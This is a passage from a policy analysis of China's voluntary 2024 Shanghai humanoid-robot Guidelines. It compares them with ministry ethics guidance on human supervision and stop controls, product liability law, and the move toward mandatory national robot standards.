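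The science ministry's ethics guidelines for intelligent robot research and development (智能机器人研发伦理指引) treat human control in more detail than Article 22 does. An AI ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee prepared them. Research institutions and researchers are to use them for reference (参考使用), according to People's Daily's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026), so, like the Shanghai text, they are not binding.

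Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) reported that developers should keep robots under effective human supervision and build in ways for people to intervene and take over, so that they can pause, adjust or terminate the robot's operation when necessary. This improves on Article 22 because people can intervene whenever necessary, without first losing control or showing a violation, and have options short of a full stop. For example, the robot bending over the man in the chair could pause while still balancing, or lower itself slowly. But the published summaries do not mention what position a robot should end up in, or how to protect the channel used to stop it from intruders.

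A person cannot steer dozens of joints by hand, so taking over a humanoid will usually mean giving it simple orders while its software keeps it upright. Someone who takes over suddenly also needs time to understand what the robot was doing. Li Tao of Nankai University said in Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026) that supervision requires a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. Li also said that human safety comes first when it conflicts with technical efficiency. The Shanghai guidelines never state this priority outright.

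For highly autonomous robots, including those that keep learning, developers should set the boundary between the robot's own decisions and human oversight, and specify when a person must confirm an action. This fills much of the gap in Article 19. The care robot could choose its own arm movements but would need a nurse's or relative's approval before changing how it gave medicine. Developers still have to choose these confirmation points well, because people will approve without reading if the robot asks too often, and the yoghurt problem will return if it asks too rarely.

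Under the ministry's guidelines, developers should also reassess the risks, repeat the ethics review if necessary and keep records after a major technical update, new functions, greater autonomy or a move to a different setting. A warehouse robot that starts work in a nursing home would clearly need a new assessment. A monthly software update is less clear, because many small updates can add up to a large change even if none is "major" alone. Still, this provision is much more useful than a bare ban on changing methods without permission.

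### What Chapter IV leaves out

Perlo and colleagues classify the risks of embodied AI as physical, informational, economic or social. Chapter IV covers parts of the first two, mainly injury, illegal use and privacy. It does not address job losses, robots that treat some people worse than others, or false information from a robot that its owner trusts. The guidelines are short, though, and job losses may belong in labour policy.

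The omission of compensation is more serious, because a chapter on risk should cover what happens after an injury. Perlo and colleagues give the example of an autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ, where it is unclear who is to blame and how the patient collects damages. They recommend clearer liability rules and mandatory testing and certification, though they studied American, British and EU policy, not Chinese policy.

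Articles 1202 and 1203 of China's Civil Code already make a producer liable for harm from a defective product and let the victim claim from the producer or the seller. But Article 41 of the Product Quality Law excuses a producer that proves the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. A maker could use that defence if its robot learned a dangerous movement in the owner's kitchen. The stop function adds another uncertainty, since a victim might sue a developer for failing to stop a robot or for stopping it and making it fall. The science ministry's guidelines make humans ultimately responsible and call for records throughout development, which would help a victim prove what went wrong. The published accounts mention no rule on who pays.

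Chapter IV also has no rule on identity marking. Under the ministry's guidelines, a robot should carry an easily recognised sign that it is a robot, and developers may not hide that it isn't human or make it imitate a person closely enough to mislead people. This matters most for robots with lifelike faces and skin, and less for metal humanoids that nobody would mistake for a person. Someone knocked down by a humanoid in the street would need a different mark, similar to a number plate, to identify its owner.

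## Voluntary signature and the move to binding standards

The Rule of Law Forum issues and revises the Guidelines under Article 29. Article 30 opens them for joint signature, and each signatory carries them out voluntarily (自愿执行). The Chinese version invites 机构 (a word that covers companies, universities and associations) from anywhere in the world. The English version invites "international organizations", which normally means bodies like the United Nations and would exclude a single robot maker. The drafters must have meant the Chinese wording, since none of the five Shanghai signatories is an international organisation.

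To join, an organisation writes to an e-mail address printed under the text. There are no entry conditions and no procedure for leaving or expelling anyone. It is also unclear what happens to existing signatures when the forum revises the text. If the forum later added a compensation fund, a company that signed in 2024 could reasonably reply that it had never agreed to pay into one.

### Legal force

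Failing to follow a "should" in the Guidelines carries no penalty. A developer that signs them can leave out an interrupt control without facing a fine or recall. Several other kinds of Chinese documents on robots look similar, but some are much harder to ignore.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Effect on a company that ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guidelines | Organisations that choose to sign | None under the text | The 2024 text |
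| Ministry guidance | A ministry | Usually no direct penalty, but perhaps less state support | MIIT's 2023 guidance on humanoids |
| Recommended standard | A state body or, for group standards, an association | None, unless a law, a contract or the company's own declaration makes it binding | Planned industry standards for humanoids in substations |
| Local regulation | A local people's congress or its standing committee | Any penalties in the regulation, within that locality | Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation |
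| Mandatory national standard | The State Council or a body it authorises | No right to make, sell or import the product | Nine humanoid projects, proposed in December 2026 |

The Guidelines differ from a local regulation mostly in procedure. The standing committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted the *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) at a formal session. Ministry guidance is looser. MIIT's opinions, summarised in Akin Gump's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023), call for demonstration production lines and a reliable supply chain by 2027. A single company can hardly violate such goals, but local officials take them as a sign of what to fund.

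Standards are the easiest to misread, because a "national standard" sounds binding but may be only recommended. Under Article 2 of the Standardization Law, companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard, as China Justice Observer notes in its summary of the law. Industry standards are always recommended, not mandatory. Science and Technology Daily's *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026) described the industry standards that MIIT put out for comment in July 2026, which cover humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories.

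*Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* (Chen and Liu, 2024) argues that a mandatory standard is not itself law. It contains technical requirements, not rights and duties, and its force comes from the law that requires companies to comply. This limits how much of the Guidelines could become a mandatory standard, because drafters would first have to turn terms like "human dignity" into requirements specific enough to check. Article 8 of the national rules on mandatory standards, in force since June 2020, also requires a clearly identified department to supervise each standard and a legal basis for dealing with breaches. Electrical safety meets these conditions much more easily than "human values" does.

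Existing law binds robot companies whether or not they sign the Guidelines. Zhang Li, a professor of civil law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that the Civil Code and the laws on personal information and data security already formed a basic framework. Zhang also cited the interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, which five national departments issued and which took effect on 15 July 2026. If a companion robot sends recordings of a family's living room to its maker, which trains a model on them without asking, the maker faces no consequence for ignoring Article 20 of the Guidelines. Under the personal information law, however, it may owe the family compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Zhang still thought companion robots needed more detailed standards, liability rules and enforcement.

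A signature could have some indirect legal effect. China's law against unfair competition bans misleading publicity, so a company that advertised its signature but ignored the Guidelines might be breaking that law. A hospital could write Article 22 into a purchase contract. A court might also consult the Guidelines when deciding what a careful developer would have done, though it would not have to follow them.

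### The argument for starting with a voluntary text

Shi Weidong of the Law Society presented the open list of signatories and the promised updates as a form of joint rule-making. According to China Electronics News, Shi said this would prepare the way for 标准化法律文件, literally "standardised legal documents", which could mean legislation or a model text for others to copy. Article 24 contains a similar idea. The Chinese text encourages the parties concerned to go first (先行) in making rules, standards and laws that apply within a limited scope, as part of action based on consensus. The English version omits "first" and so loses most of the article's point.

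Shi's plan assumes that people can usefully agree on rules before there is a law. There is a good case for this, because few people had lived or worked with a humanoid in July 2024 and legislators would have been guessing. If Shanghai had made Article 22 compulsory that summer, developers might have complied by fitting remote power cut-offs, and some robots would have fallen on the people they were helping. A forum can correct a voluntary text more easily than a congress can amend a regulation. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes the general problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its effects and hard to control once those effects are visible and people depend on it.

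The five signatories represent only a narrow consensus. Article 23 calls for bilateral and multilateral mechanisms that bring together scientists, companies and lawyers from around the world, and Article 28 calls for governance rules to be integrated and synchronised globally. Both would need governments to take part, and no government signed. Article 24 is also in tension with Article 28. If Shanghai and Hangzhou each go first with their own rules, someone has to reconcile them later, and companies that have built their robots to one city's rules will resist. Agreement also means little when the wording is vague. A robot maker and a patients' group could both endorse "dignity" and still disagree about whether a robot may block a patient's door.

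Shi's plan also needs signatories to act on what they sign. Some probably would, since a nursing home choosing between two similar robots may prefer the maker that has signed, and companies may hope that joining early will give them a say in the eventual law. But nobody checks. The Guidelines require no annual statement or audit and offer no way to complain about a signatory, so the nursing home cannot tell a maker that spent a year on a safe stop from one that did nothing beyond e-mailing to sign. Careful companies are the most likely to sign because they have the least to change, while careless ones can stay away without penalty. Four of the five original signatories do not make robots, so they have little of Chapter IV to carry out. Even a one-page yearly statement of which articles each signatory had put into practice, and how, would have helped buyers a great deal.

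The last step, turning experience into law, requires someone to collect and publish that experience. A developer that has tried several ways of stopping an unsteady robot has learned something legislators could use, but it has commercial reasons not to share it, especially if someone was hurt. The Guidelines seem designed to address this, since Article 26 provides for a public safety report and Article 28 for a case library.

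Liu's main argument is that the biggest risk of embodied AI is "governance lag", in which robots spread faster than public institutions can observe the effects and respond, so other harms take hold before anyone deals with them. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By this test, the Guidelines alone did nothing to shorten the lag, and the mandatory standards proposed in December 2026 have not yet done so either.

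The test is strict, and Liu is mainly concerned with jobs, wages and market power, not with falls and injuries. Liu also accepts that most robots built on general-purpose models are still in research, pilots or early sales, which leaves some time. The test is still a fair standard for Shi's plan, because if the Guidelines prepare for a law, their value depends on that law coming while robot makers can still change their designs cheaply.

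### What became of the promises

Web searches up to early December 2026 for the Guidelines and the Article 26 report by name, and for the 2025 and 2026 rule-of-law forums, found no sixth signatory, revised text or safety report. The searches did not cover the Law Society's own website, where an update would most likely appear, or look for the think tank or the case library by name, so the Society may have kept some of its promises without attracting notice.

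Several later documents could have mentioned a follow-up to the Guidelines but did not. In March 2025 Xinmin Weekly described the Guidelines much as the press had in July 2024. The Shanghai government's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence* (2025) provides for a safety risk assessment framework, public participation and shared governance, all close to the aims of the Guidelines, but does not mention the Guidelines by name. Under the plan, a company can receive up to one million yuan for leading the drafting or revision of a standard, but it receives nothing for signing the Guidelines. A company with few engineers to spare therefore has a clear reason to assign them to standards work.

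The World AI Conference has moved on to other texts. Li Qian (2025), in *New regulatory framework to govern global AI*, reported that the 2025 conference's standardisation forum released several governance documents, including on AI ethics. On 17 July 2026 another forum began drafting Global Guidelines on Industrial Embodied Intelligence, which are to cover safety and ethics in manufacturing. China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) did not connect them with the 2024 Guidelines, although the two overlap. Yicai did not mention the 2024 Guidelines when it reported the industry's July 2026 appeal on companion robots, or in its editorial of 3 December 2026, which called for strict rules and reviewed the year's main documents. These omissions suggest that the 2024 Guidelines have a low profile, though people drafting newer rules may have read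 them.

The searches also found no legal study assessing the Guidelines, though they did not target academic databases. *人形仿生机器人的商业伦理困境与协同治理*, a study of related questions in Lingnan University's collection, argues that disputes over responsibility, privacy and emotional dependence already go beyond what existing laws and technical specifications cover.

If the Article 26 report does not exist, its absence is probably the most serious gap. The article provides for a *Global Humanoid Robot Safety Assessment Report* at regular intervals, with channels for the public to comment and take part in supervision. But it does not require any one signatory to write the report or define the interval. A useful report would need to count robots in use as well as accidents, since twenty falls among a hundred robots are much worse than twenty among ten thousand. It would also need figures from makers that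 never signed. Liu proposes judging such reporting by how often it appears, how late the figures are and what share of deployments they cover. Liu notes that the 2026 national standard system does not set up regular reporting on deployment, so Article 26 addresses a need that formal standards had not yet met.

A different project may supply some of the data. In June 2026 a management platform for humanoids, led by MIIT's standards committee, opened in Beijing. It is meant to track each robot from development to recycling, using a 29-character code that would identify the robot's country, maker, model and serial number, according to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Investigators could use the codes to trace a robot that knocked someone down and to find out how many others of that model were in use.

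### The path through formal standards

The two standards that the innovation centre and its partners issued later in 2024 are grading schemes, which Li Qian covered in *Shanghai takes national lead in humanoid robots*. One grades humanoids from L1 to L4 by their intelligence and their ability to move, handle objects and work. The other grades embodied intelligence from G1 to G5. Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025) first calls them national standards and later group standards. "Group standards" is more plausible, because a research centre and some companies cannot issue a national standard.

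Xing Boyang, who directs research and development at the centre, said there that one of the hard parts was deciding what counts as a humanoid and what is only a "pan-humanoid". The grades measure ability, and a more able robot is not necessarily safer. A regulator could still use them to improve safety by attaching stricter duties to the higher grades.

National bodies then took up the work. In April 2025 the authorities approved the drafting of the first national standards for humanoids, covering perception, planning, movement and carrying out tasks, according to the Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). MIIT set up its committee on humanoid robots and embodied intelligence in December 2025, according to the World Internet Conference. The ministry's plan for the committee had prioritized perception, component interfaces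 and testing, and left safety and ethics standards to preliminary research.

Safety and ethics had become a higher priority by the end of February 2026, when the committee published its standard system and made them one of its six parts. More than 120 organisations helped to draft it, according to Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics* (2026). A standard system is a plan for which standards to write, so it put no new duty on any maker. But the committee's secretary-general, Liang Liang, and one of its deputy chairs, Jiang Lei, told state television that safety standards were the most pressing need. In excerpts printed in China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026), they included among these standards rules on when robots may decide for themselves and when humans should intervene. Articles 19 and 22 of the Guidelines deal with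 the same problem.

Jiang also said the committee aimed to finish each round of standard-setting within six months, which would shorten the lag Liu worries about. That pace is reasonable for a plug or a data format, but it may be too quick for a rule on how a robot should stop while holding a person, because a mistake in the standard would affect every maker.

MIIT next released a draft plan for 100 key standards in August 2026, open for comment until 23 September. Xinhua reported that it also covers methods for grading robots, unique identifiers, ethical requirements and assessments of social impact. Many of the standards will probably be voluntary, since the draft sets a target for how many companies apply them, which would be unnecessary if every maker had to follow them. The nine projects of December 2026, including the one on ethics, are therefore a bigger change than the 100 standards,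 if the authorities finish them.

The Guidelines may have influenced this work through Jiang, the innovation centre's chief scientist, who is the most visible link. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* has 76 names, and he is one of five deputy chairs. He presumably knows the text and is well placed to bring its ideas into national standards. According to the Pudong government, the working group on the centre's data-set standard has 58 experts from 12 countries and regions. This is closer to the global cooperation in Article 28 than anything known to have come from the forum.

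Jiang's seat on the committee is weak evidence that the Guidelines influenced the standards. The forum's programme shows that his talk on the morning of the release was about open-source innovation, not governance, and none of his published remarks on the standard system mentions the Guidelines. The other four signatories do not appear on the committee's list. The shared attention to privacy and emergency stops is also weak evidence, because anyone thinking about heavy machines in people's homes would soon consider both. Chinese drafters normally publish a draft standard with notes explaining the basis for its main requirements. If the notes to the nine planned standards cite the Guidelines, that would be much stronger evidence of influence.
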